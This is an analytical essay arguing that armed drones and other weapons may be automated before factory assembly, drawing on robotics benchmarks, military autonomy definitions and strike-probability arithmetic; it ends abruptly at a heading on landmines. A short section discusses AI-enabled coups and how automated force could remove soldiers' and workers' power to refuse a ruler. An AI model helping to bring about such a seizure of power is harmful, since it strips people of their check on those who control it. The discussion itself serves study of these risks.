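# Can force be automated before the factory? Armed drones, loitering munitions and sentry guns

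## The claim that force could be automated before the factory

A small drone carrying explosives can destroy a tank, but no robot in 2026 could assemble one unaided. In *The future of war is the future of society* (Noahpinion, 2025), the economist Noah Smith wrote that drones can now destroy tanks, artillery, infantry and other targets at fairly long range, and that they cost far less than a soldier or a large vehicle. Robots that handle objects with care are at a much earlier stage. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gave folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what current systems can do.

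This contrast bears on which kinds of human work machines will take over first. Work can be divided into three broad kinds. Office work happens at a desk or on a screen. Production means making, building and repairing physical things. Force is the work that soldiers, armed police and guards do for a state: striking, threatening, holding ground, arresting and guarding. The claim here is that force could be automated before production, because destroying things takes much less manual skill than making them. Much writing on automation instead expects force to be automated last.

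### Two expected orders

The usual expectation that office work will be automated first, then factories, then force combines separate claims, and few writers argue for all of them. *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues for the first step. It gives three reasons why office tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. They are less varied, at least in the areas that matter most, such as AI research. They produce documents and meeting notes from which a machine can learn, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. They also take place entirely on computers, where there are no physical obstacles to slow them down. Events so far fit this argument. Binder's article, which cited laundry as a sign of progress in robotics, also reported that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped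 writing their own code.

One reason to expect force to be automated after the factory is that an army of robots needs an industry that can build robots. *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army*, from the technology think tank RethinkX, assumes that the robot workers already exist and warns that an owner could quickly and cheaply turn them into fighters. This is a reason to expect a large humanoid army to come late, but not flying bombs, which people can build in ordinary factories.

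The other reason to doubt the claim is that war is disorderly. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds where institutions provide favourable conditions, which war may not. The Modern War Institute at West Point drew a similar lesson from civilian jobs, where repetitive tasks are the easiest to automate and low-skilled work in unpredictable places, such as gardening or plumbing, is harder. A patrol is more like plumbing than assembly-line work. Even within the armed forces, office work has often been expected to be automated before combat. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robots poised to take over wide range of military jobs* (2017), the political scientist Michael Horowitz expected the US military to start with back-office costs and non-combat jobs such as transport.

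The inverted order puts force before the factory and leaves the office where it was. Smith's essay quotes his 2013 forecast that armed drones might replace the human infantryman within a couple of decades, but it makes no comparison with factory workers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, collects several similar forecasts. In 2014 General Robert Cone, who had led the US Army's training command, suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. In 2017 John Bassett, a British analyst, predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2020 Sir Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, said that a quarter of Britain's troops could be robots within ten years.

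These forecasts don't distinguish the number of machines from the number of people they replace. Smith reports that the US Army is ordering a million drones, close to the 1.28 million people on active duty across all the US services in 2024. If a small drone counts as a combat robot, Bassett was not far off. But the army is buying those drones to equip its soldiers, and the purchase by itself doesn't replace any soldiers. US forces have shrunk, but *Ghost in the Machine* also describes a recruiting shortfall of 41,000 in 2023, so the decline is weak evidence that machines have replaced anyone.

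### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that force could be automated before the factory depends on dexterity, meaning the skill to grasp, turn, fit and join objects without damaging them. The argument has five premises.

1. Production needs dexterity. Someone has to seat the connector, thread the bolt and route the cable. Binder accepts this as a description of today's factories and denies that it is permanent. Engineers designed every process around workers with hands, he argues, and a tool for a machine could bolt straight onto a robot arm with no fingers to grip it. If he is right, the factory may not have to wait for skilled robot hands at all. The evidence to look at is which parts of manufacturing have resisted automation after decades of effort, and why.

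2. Dexterity is what robots lack most. The pattern has a name, Moravec's paradox: skills that people find effortless are often the hardest to give a machine. Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI* accordingly listed intricate tasks suited to human hands among the jobs likely to last. The gap is real, but its cause matters for how long it will stay open. Binder points out that industrial arms have outdone human arms in force and precision for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. What has been missing is control. Coefficient Giving, the funder that employs him, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robot manipulation train on roughly 1% of the computing power that leading models use in other fields. Data appears to be the scarce input, and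 it could become plentiful quickly once many robots are at work. Results from robots on real assembly tasks are the test here.

3. Destroying and threatening need little dexterity. A drone that strikes a vehicle touches it once and has no need to leave it intact. A gun on a motorised mount touches nothing. The record of border guns, armed drones and loitering munitions (flying weapons that wait over an area, then destroy themselves by striking a target) shows how far this holds. So does the record of ground robots, which have to cope with mud and rubble. There is a complication behind the weapon, where people still have to build, load, launch and repair it, mostly by hand.

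4. Nothing else holds back the automation of force as strongly as the lack of dexterity holds back the factory. There are plenty of candidates. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. Governments may withhold permission, and commanders may not trust a machine to tell a soldier from a farmer or to stay loyal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models in 2026 partly on the ground of error: in the words quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, current systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A mistake in a cardboard box costs a box. On the other side, a state at war may accept error rates that no factory manager would. Rules of engagement, failures in the field and what armies do under pressure all bear on this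 premise.

5. Destruction and threat are enough to do the work of soldiers and guards. Much of that work is coercion, which means getting people to do or not do something by threatening harm, and which the economist Thomas Schelling separated from simply taking or destroying. A machine that can hurt can in principle coerce. But soldiers also search houses, take prisoners, carry the wounded and stand on ground so that nobody else can. *Ghost in the Machine* contends that cheap war by machine tends to leave a loss of control on the ground which only large numbers of foot soldiers can repair. Vision of Humanity, a site that publishes research on peace and conflict, reports the view that most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies and will not fight directly. What threats by machine have actually obtained, and how many people armies keep beside their machines, are the facts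 that count.

In this argument, the factory is automated later because production needs dexterity, which robots lack. Weapons are automated sooner because destruction needs little dexterity, provided no other obstacle takes its place. Those four claims imply that striking will be automated early. They imply that soldiers will be replaced early only if the last premise also holds, that striking and threatening make up most of what soldiers do. The argument is also comparative, so force could prove very hard to automate and still come first if the factory proved harder. A sudden advance in robot hands would put the factory first again, even if nothing about war changed.

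### What "automated" means, and who fires

People who disagree about whether force is being automated often use "automated" in different senses. They may mean that machines can do a task, that machines already do it, or that it would continue if the people involved refused to work.

Automation can be feasible long before it is widely used. An automatic telephone switch existed by 1892, but the number of human operators kept rising until about 1920. Automation that is in use can still depend on people. A supermarket self-checkout takes payments all day, but the shop shuts if the staff walk out. A thermostat is independent of people for a while, because it will keep heating an office when the whole staff is on strike, but eventually the boiler needs a mechanic. Independence is therefore a matter of how long a system can run without people, and how long it needs to run depends on the purpose.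 Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a coup has sometimes taken only a few battalions. A few days of independence might be enough for a coup, while an occupation would need years.

Some weapons can already operate with more autonomy than their users allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out its whole mission by itself. But an operator makes the final decision to strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

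A separate scale measures how much control a person keeps over firing. The Pentagon has its own terms for this in a policy document, Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these terms sort weapons by the operator's role and depend little on how sophisticated the machine is.

| Level of control | Who fires | Nearest Pentagon term | Everyday counterpart |
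| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote control | A person | Semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop" | A radio-controlled toy car |
| Supervised autonomy | The machine, unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised, or "human on the loop" | Cruise control, which holds a car's speed until the driver brakes |
| Full autonomy | The machine, which also selects the target, with no person involved | Autonomous, or "human out of the loop" | A garden sprinkler with a motion sensor, which soaks a passing cat while the owner is out |

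The match is loosest in the top row. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous class includes missiles that steer themselves to a target an operator has chosen, but the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand all the way. Both count here as remote control, because a person decides to fire. Terminal guidance, software that takes over for the last stretch of flight, does not change that. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could then complete the strike if the radio link failed. The official terms may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

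A weapon can also be uncrewed, meaning that nobody is aboard, without being automated. A remotely flown drone still needs an equally trained pilot, who sits behind a screen instead of in a cockpit. Smith's essay names the supply of skilled pilots as a limit on how many drones can fly at once. Working remotely makes pilots only partly safer, because jamming has pushed drone units towards fibre-optic cable, and their operators have to stay fairly near the front. Michael Kofman, a military analyst quoted in the essay, observed that Ukrainian casualties had shifted from the infantry towards drone operators, supply troops and others in supporting roles.

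The Pentagon is also planning jobs for people in robotics. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, which is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that one of the first tasks in the founding memo was to direct the services on career fields for robotics. Whether the new specialists will outnumber the soldiers whose work they take over is an open question that can't be answered by counting drones.

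### Why the order matters

Rulers who need soldiers and workers must keep both willing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, who can question or refuse an order. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes the ways people can refuse: drivers strike, police stand back and let a protest topple the government, soldiers mutiny. The order of automation determines which refusal loses its power first. If factories are automated while people still do the fighting, a ruler can do without the workers' labour but still needs soldiers willing to act against them, many of whom will have relatives among the people they are told to disperse. If force is automated first, workers can still strike and do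 damage, but the ruler no longer needs people willing to break the strike.

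## Why making things takes skilled hands

Machines can replace soldiers before factory workers only if factory work stays hard to automate for longer. Plugging a cable into a socket, for example, takes a person a few seconds, but in 2026 it still involved several separate problems for a robot. Cars, computers and drones contain many such connections.

### Plugging in a cable, step by step

In *Contact Harness* (2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues had a robot arm insert 15 types of connector, ten times each. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, chose the arm's movements one at a time, using camera images, force readings from the wrist and signals from touch sensors in the fingers. The researchers' instructions divided the job into stages that a human assembler goes through almost without noticing.

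A worker starts by finding the cable and picking it up. The experiment skipped this substantial part of the job by starting each trial with the plug already in the gripper and the socket in view. In tests reported in *ReTac-ACT* (2026), two camera-based methods missed 40% and 70% of their grasps, while a method that added touch sensing missed none. Limp materials are harder still because they have no fixed shape and no single correct place to hold them, as the humanoid robot maker Figure explains from experience in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports separate results for lining up a flat cable and inserting it. The robot lined up the cable in 43 of 50 trials. Once the cable was lined up, the robot pushed it into its housing in 49 of 50.

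Next the robot has to align the plug with the socket, and a precise arm is not enough. The arm in *ContactDP* (2026) could return to the same point within 0.03 mm, but the connectors' specifications allowed their dimensions to vary by 0.13 mm either way. The plug can also shift between the fingers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Facet-0* that success depends on the final millimetre, where a small error in position turns into sideways force, friction or a jam. A movement that jams the plug can look the same on camera as one that inserts it cleanly.

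At this stage the fingers often hide the plug from the cameras, so the robot has to rely on force and touch. A force sensor registers resistance, but its reading also rises if a finger bumps into the casing. Touch sensors in the fingertips add information about the plug itself. With a clearance of 0.1 mm, the touch-equipped system in *ReTac-ACT* succeeded in 80% of insertions, compared with 15% and 0% for the camera-based methods. The robot in *Touch2Insert* (2026) succeeded in more than 95% of attempts with headphone jacks and Lightning plugs but did worse with USB-C, which leaves less room for error.

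Then the robot has to correct its position. It slides the plug across the face of the socket until it meets the opening, and shifts or tilts it to reduce the sideways load while still pushing. A large AI model takes seconds to choose a movement, but the contact can change within hundredths of a second, so Shan and colleagues put a much faster control loop underneath the model. This loop makes the arm give way like a spring and stops it from pushing further in any direction where the force has passed a limit. In simulation, the system succeeded in eight out of ten insertions with the fast loop and none without it.

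Finally, the robot has to confirm that the plug is fully in, which a camera image can't establish. Shan and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the plug had reached its mechanical stop, and the arm succeeded in 136 of 150 trials. Successful trials took 378 seconds on average, about 90% of which went to the model's reasoning and observation. Some trials failed because small plugs rotated between the fingers, and a tighter grip would have damaged the touch sensors. Others failed because a Micro USB plug filled only a few pixels of the camera image, or because the connection to the AI model dropped.

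Training data is scarce for the stages that involve contact. Language models learned from existing text, but few people have recorded how hard they press on a plug. Deng and colleagues list two earlier collections of assembly data with synchronised force readings, which hold about 31 and 13 hours, and they gathered about 1,000 hours themselves. The title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), by Guo, Jin and colleagues, gives a figure of over 100,000 hours for general robot movement. A model trained on Deng and colleagues' dataset succeeded in only 16% of trials on five computer-assembly tasks, about the same as the best rival method's 15%. Success rose to 38% when the model also learned from the outcomes of its own attempts, and to 82% when it adapted to each task on the robot.

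### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so thoroughly that people hardly notice using them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort.

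The gap between AI's reasoning and its physical skill was still visible in November 2026. In *RoboBuilder* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to calculate the positions of parts from several camera views, which is geometry that most people couldn't do. But it put the part within a millimetre of its target in only 5.7% of the tasks.

Some of the paradox is out of date, however. Moravec counted mobility among the hard skills, but a humanoid robot made by Figure walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps while connected to a power cable, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots, while picking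 something up without crushing it is difficult because it takes exactly the right amount of force. On this view, robots still struggle with careful contact with objects, but no longer with movement in general.

### How factories avoid needing hands

Factories have used robots for decades by avoiding these problems. As Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* explains, a conventional line delivers every part to the same place, facing the same way, so the arm can repeat a fixed movement. Clamps, trays and feeders position the parts, so the robot doesn't have to find or align them.

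Setting up a robot on a production line usually costs more than the robot itself. If preparing a line for one product costs $500,000, that adds 50 cents to the cost of each phone in a run of a million, but $500 to each specialised pump in a run of a thousand. A new design may also need new clamps and programming. Hand assembly therefore tends to survive where batches are small or designs change often.

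Some work has been hard to automate even in large batches. People still assemble car wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a vehicle, almost entirely by hand. Sewing is also hard to automate, and some manufacturers have tried stiffening fabric with chemicals so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal. In foundries, people grind excess metal off castings because each casting comes out slightly different.

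But much production needs little work by hand. In a refinery or a cement works, liquids, gases and powders move through pipes and along conveyors, so there is little to grasp. In chip factories, machines move the silicon wafers, which people would contaminate or damage, and Lee expects that most routine tasks there are already automated. Policy Gradients also describes "lights-out" factories, which run with minimal human supervision. FANUC, a robot manufacturer, builds robots in them, and Xiaomi assembles phones in them.

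The premise that production needs dexterity therefore doesn't hold for all production. But highly automated plants still need people to install and repair the machines. Lee says chip factories keep staff on at night because machines sometimes break and fixing them takes specialised knowledge. Factories also automated the easy jobs long ago, so the people still on the line are disproportionately doing work that robots couldn't do. The premise still holds for assembling varied or limp parts and for repairing machines. That is enough to compare workers with soldiers, because many factory workers still do these jobs.

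### What robots could do in late 2026

*RoboBuilder*, by researchers at New York University and NVIDIA, measured how accurately AI models could assemble things in simulation. Each of its 280 tasks was to pick up one part and put it in the right place. With instructions in words, GPT-6 Astra came within 10 mm of the target in 48% of tasks and within 1 mm in 1.8%. When it could also write and run its own code, these figures rose to 61% and 5.7%. Three models built specifically to control robots each came within 10 mm in fewer than 2% of tasks.

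Results were worse for whole assemblies. Bhat and colleagues also set 15 multi-step jobs, mostly flat-pack furniture, and GPT-6 Astra put every part within 10 mm of its target in only one, a small table. The average attempt took 107 minutes. When the researchers printed the table's parts and used a real arm, the robot fitted all the pegs but placed them unevenly. These tests relied mainly on cameras, without the touch sensing that helped with connectors, so they may understate what a purpose-built system could do. Still, other benchmarks show the same weakness. In *DexArena* (2026), success rates for assembling furniture from start to finish ranged from 0 to 8%. In *JARVIS* (2026), which tests models on building with bricks, scores were much lower for jobs with three to five bricks than for those with one or two.

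Robots do much better on narrow tasks that they have practised. Generalist's GEN-1 model reached 99% reliability on such tasks, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), robots trained on about an hour of demonstrations for each connector averaged a 92.8% success rate, but the paper notes that industrial automation requires close to 100%. Robots succeed less often in unfamiliar places. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

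The phone and car maker Xiaomi has published unusually detailed results from a car factory. In an early trial, a humanoid robot fitted nuts for three hours without help, taking 76 seconds per cycle and succeeding 90.2% of the time, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. That is about 14 failures in 140 cycles. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the success rate had reached 98% by July 2026, one percentage point below that of human workers. At 76 seconds per cycle, the robot would still fail about once an hour.

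If a product needs 50 operations, raising the success rate of each from 98% to 99% raises the share of products without a fault from about 36% to about 61%. Factories already inspect and repair what people make, so they can tolerate some errors by robots too, but somebody has to fix them. In November, Xiaomi's robot worked an eight-hour shift for the first time and corrected errors by itself, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). It sorted side covers for car consoles. The covers are harder to handle than boxes because they are flexible, but sorting them is not assembly. IT之家's report on the same trial, *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026), cites a forecast that a carmaker may fully automate assembly by 2030, and names wiring harnesses and cockpits as two obstacles that humanoids will struggle to overcome soon.

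Many of the other humanoids in industry carry and load things. Robots from the Chinese company AgiBot moved more than 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations with almost no errors, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Figure's robots have handled sheet metal at a BMW plant and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, and Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that 40 newer ones have since started working there. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Even the near-term "robot factory" described in *ROSA* (2026) has human operators who step in when something unusual happens.

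Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from theme parks, shops and other public venues. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in September that aims to make over 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). In *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, Blake (2026) roughly estimates that an industrial humanoid costs between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, and puts battery life at two to four hours, against factory shifts of eight to twelve. Limited dexterity is therefore not the only thing keeping these machines out of factory jobs.

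### Are bodies or software the bottleneck?

Specialists disagree about what mainly holds robots back. Cotra leans towards software. She points out that companies already make thousands of humanoids, and suspects that these are not very useful because they have bad "brains". Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher who has worked at DeepMind, takes a similar view in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*. He considers robot hardware fairly mature, partly because other industries paid for its development. Cheap motors came from electric skateboards and power drills, and cameras that once cost hundreds of dollars now cost a few. Until recently, a team of experts had to write specialised software for each new task. Julian hopes that a business will instead be able to train a general model on its own task using a week to a month of data.

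Lee puts more weight on the body. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however good its software is. Figure's experience at BMW gives this some support, since Sacra reports that the company redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics after reliability problems there. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, raised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers may not yet have the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands. If so, the shortage of data is partly a hardware problem. Others reply that robots could use different sensors from people, as self-driving cars do with lidar. Figure has since added cameras to its robot's palms and touch sensors to its fingertips, according to the company's *Introducing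 Helix 02*.

The connector experiments contain evidence for both sides. Shan and colleagues compared several control systems on the same simulated arm. Their own system succeeded in eight insertions out of ten and the best of the specially trained models in two, so better software alone made a large difference. Software also accounts for most of the slowness. With faster access to the model and a memory of earlier attempts, the average time to insert one type of power plug fell from 315 seconds to 96. But better software can't do much about a plug that slips because the fingers have too little to hold, or about a sensor that would break under a firmer grip. Software appears to be the main limit on whether a robot can do a task at all, and hardware the main limit on whether it can do the task all day at a reasonable cost.

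How long factory workers would keep their advantage depends partly on whether the bottleneck is software or hardware. If it is software, a company could improve every robot it has sold with an update, and factory work could be automated soon after office work. If it is the robots' hands and motors, someone has to design, build and deliver new machines. Lee expects that to take 10 to 20 years from the first working prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots.

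## Why destroying things takes less skill of hand

A robot that plugs in a cable has to leave the plug and socket intact, which accounts for most of the difficulty. A weapon that hits a truck doesn't have to keep the truck intact, so many strikes need very little dexterity. But the weapon may still have to tell its target apart from everything around it.

### What a strike leaves out

A weapon's job is done once it hits its target, but an assembly robot still has the hard part of its job to do after it makes contact. Farm robots show the same difference. The laser-weeding robots in *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025) cross a field, find weeds and kill them with a beam, so they don't need to grip anything. An apple-picking robot has to grasp each fruit and put it in a bin without damaging it. In trials described in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple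 Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026), 2.4–4.9% of the robot's apples had bruises after a month in cold storage, compared with 1.1–1.3% of hand-picked apples.

Reaching a target can take skill too. In *Mass Precision Strike*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Bronk and Watling (2024) conclude that crew skill and flight planning largely determine how effective drones are. But a pilot's manual skill lies in steering, which autopilots have done for decades without having to grip anything.

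A munition also carries its own energy. A worker tightening a bolt has to supply the force and judge how much is enough, but an explosive supplies the force itself, and nobody has to control it after impact. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, roughly what a labourer working at a steady 100 watts produces in twelve hours. Skilled workers may have been needed to make the munition, but they did that work earlier, in a factory.

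The target doesn't have to survive, either. Recycling plants, which take apart the same phones that factories assemble, show how much this matters. *RAISE* (Liu, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2025) explains that taking phones apart without damage relies heavily on people and is often impractical. The paper's own system saws through all four sides of the phone, and a suction gripper then sorts the layers. It processes more than 120 phones an hour and succeeds with 98.9% of them.

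Apple made a similar change with its recycling robot, Daisy. Wallpaper's *What Daisy did next* explains that robots are slow at undoing tiny screws, and that Daisy became feasible because it punches them out. Figures from Resource Recycling suggest that Daisy improved on its predecessor, Liam, more in size and flexibility than in speed. The second version of Liam took 11 seconds per phone and Daisy takes 18, but Daisy has four modules where Liam had 29 robots, and it accepts far more phone models. Each module still needs three or four people to manage it.

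Destruction is easy because damage is acceptable. Taking things apart isn't always easy. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), planning how to disassemble rigid parts is nearly the same problem as planning how to assemble them. Disassembly becomes easier when some damage is acceptable, but *Many-Objective-Optimized Semi-Automated Robotic Disassembly Sequences* (2024) notes that it requires precision again when every part has to survive. Sometimes only certain parts have to survive, as when Liu and colleagues removed batteries from phones. A water jet cut the phones open cleanly but took 18 minutes for each one. A hydraulic press took two minutes but often damaged the battery, which is dangerous. Saws took less than 30 seconds and left the battery intact, and the system then chilled it and knocked it loose.

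There are also far more ways to break a thing than to build it correctly. Aristotle said much the same of conduct, in a line quoted in *The Anna Karenina Principle*, where he observes that people can fail in many ways but succeed in only one. If a machine has 50 connections, each either sound or faulty, only one of about 1.1 quadrillion possible combinations has no faults. Building therefore takes more labour than breaking. Dougherty (2026), in *Beast in the Machine*, gives the example of an F-35 fighter, which takes more than 40,000 working hours to build and which a small weapon can destroy on the ground.

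Counting combinations exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because most faults don't destroy anything. A tank with a broken heater can still fight, and designers add armour and backup systems so that few single faults will stop it from fighting. The attacker also has to check whether the target is out of action, much as an assembly robot has to confirm that the plug is fully in.

### One success in five, or fifty in a row

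One bad part can ruin a whole product, as when a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after that seal, models production in which every task has to succeed for the product to have its full value. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that in this model several low-skilled workers can't replace one highly skilled worker. The same fragility helps an attacker, who may need to cause only one failure in the target and can make up for a lack of skill with extra attempts.

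A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. If a product needs n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. Fifty steps at 99% give 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If an attacker makes k independent attempts and each succeeds with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Five attempts at 40% give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. To match that without correcting errors, the factory would need a success rate of about 99.8% at every step. A weapon can therefore be useful even if it fails more often than it succeeds, which isn't true of an assembly robot.

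Real robots can fall short of 92% even on a short sequence. The robot in *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* completed its whole assembly sequence in 67 of 80 trials, or about 84%.

The illustrative 61% and 92% both change a great deal with the assumptions.

| Illustrative assumptions | Calculation | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 assembly steps at 99%, no retries | 0.99⁵⁰ | 61% |
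| The same steps, with half of all errors noticed and retried once | 0.99495⁵⁰ | 78% |
| The same steps, with every error noticed and retried once | 0.9999⁵⁰ | 99.5% |
| Five independent attempts at destruction, 40% each | 1 − 0.6⁵ | 92% |
| The same attempts, but jamming stops all five half the time | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) | 46% |
| Five independent attempts at 10% each, after the opponent adapts | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |

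Factories have always inspected their work and redone it, so the 61% figure makes them look worse than they are. If a robot notices every error and can try once more with a 99% chance of success, each step fails only once in 10,000 times. Most of that gain depends on noticing the error. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered 324 cables while making 108 motors. Two operations failed, both because the software registered the cable as inserted too early. An automatic retry would have fixed neither, because the robot had not detected a problem. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a retry can also do harm, for example when a laboratory robot restarts and repeats a transfer of liquid that it has already made. People also make errors on production lines like the one for motors, and sometimes spend more than three minutes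 correcting one.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 61% is the share of products that come out right, whereas the 92% is the chance of at least one success in five attempts. A factory that needed only one good product from five attempts would get it 99% of the time. The advantage of repeated attempts therefore comes partly from a willingness to waste four weapons out of five. This makes sense only when the target is worth much more than the weapons used on it, which often wasn't the case in the past. Dougherty cites a Second World War estimate that German anti-aircraft gunners, who could make thousands of attempts, spent an average of $106,976 to bring down a heavy bomber, about the price of a B-17. Guided weapons changed this by making each attempt much more likely to succeed.

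Attempts at destruction can also fail together. If jamming stops all five drones half the time, the attacker's chance of success falls from 92% to 46%. Ten drones would raise it only to 49.7%, and no number could raise it above 50%. Each drone's 40% chance of success could itself depend on four steps at 80% each: finding, identifying, reaching and hitting the target. If the attacker misidentifies the target, the attempts will again fail together, because all the drones will go to the wrong place.

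With perfect inspection in the factory and jamming at the front, assembly has a success rate of 99.5%, against 46% for destruction. That doesn't mean assembly is easier to automate, because the calculation takes the success rate of each step as given, and the hard part is getting a robot to 99% on a task that involves contact. The comparison does show that using many weapons can make up for the poor performance of each one, but only while their failures are independent and the target is worth the weapons wasted on it.

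### Opponents and mistakes

Factory engineers can change a task until a machine can do it, but nobody can redesign an enemy to suit the machine. *Toward deep automation* describes mass production as long chains of simple devices that each make a single motion, in surroundings that engineers design together with the machines and the product. If such a device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of 1,000 of them produces 1,000 times as much as general-purpose robots would for the same money.

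Bronk and Watling estimate that a drone force needs new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, because the enemy keeps refining its countermeasures. If countermeasures cut the success rate of each attempt from 40% to 10%, the attacker would need 24 attempts to get back to a 92% chance of at least one success. A factory robot has no opponent altering its task, so once it has learned to insert a connector, it can go on doing so for years.

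This continual updating is a serious burden, but little of it requires dexterity. Bronk and Watling consider the airframe the least important component of a drone. Most of the work is engineering and analysis done at a desk, although somebody has to fit the new radio. An adapting opponent therefore makes force harder to automate, but doesn't add much of the manual work that makes assembly hard to automate.

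A factory can scrap a bad part, but an army can't undo a strike that kills the wrong person, and repeated attempts add to the danger. If each strike has a 1% risk of hitting someone it shouldn't, the chance of getting through 50 strikes without such an error is 0.99⁵⁰, the same 61% as for the assembly line. An army that has to avoid every wrongful killing needs every strike to go right, as a factory without inspection does with every step. The task is easier for an army that accepts such killings, because it only has to succeed once.

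### Telling targets apart

Destruction may need less dexterity than production but more perception and judgement. A laser weeder needs no gripper, but it must constantly tell weeds from crops because its beam would kill either. A robot on a conventional production line avoids most of this work because the same part arrives in the same place each time. In a war, many of the people and objects in view are not targets, and some of the targets are hidden.

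Dougherty, a US Air Force colonel, describes the strike as the last step in a chain that begins with finding the target and pinpointing it. Much of that chain is looking at images. In 2019 the US director of national intelligence said that, on current trends, American agencies would need more than 8 million image analysts, over five times the number of people with top-secret clearances. If office work is automated first, this part of using force should be automated early too, because it is done on screens. Dougherty expects AI to take over some of it. Some missiles already tell a real aircraft from decoy flares, and he thinks picking out a target from among other objects is only a short step further.

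When the targets are people, that step may be much longer. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for himself, the laws of war still protect him from attack. If he is stealing them to help the other side, soldiers may lawfully attack him while he does it, even though a camera could record exactly the same movements in both cases.

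The ICRC is concerned and Dougherty optimistic partly because they have different targets in mind. Dougherty's examples come from air and naval combat, where the targets are machines with recognisable shapes. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Machines could therefore take over recognising military equipment long before they can reliably judge people. But machines that kill people without judging them at all, such as landmines, are easy to make, and armies have used them for generations.

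### Landmines as automated weapons

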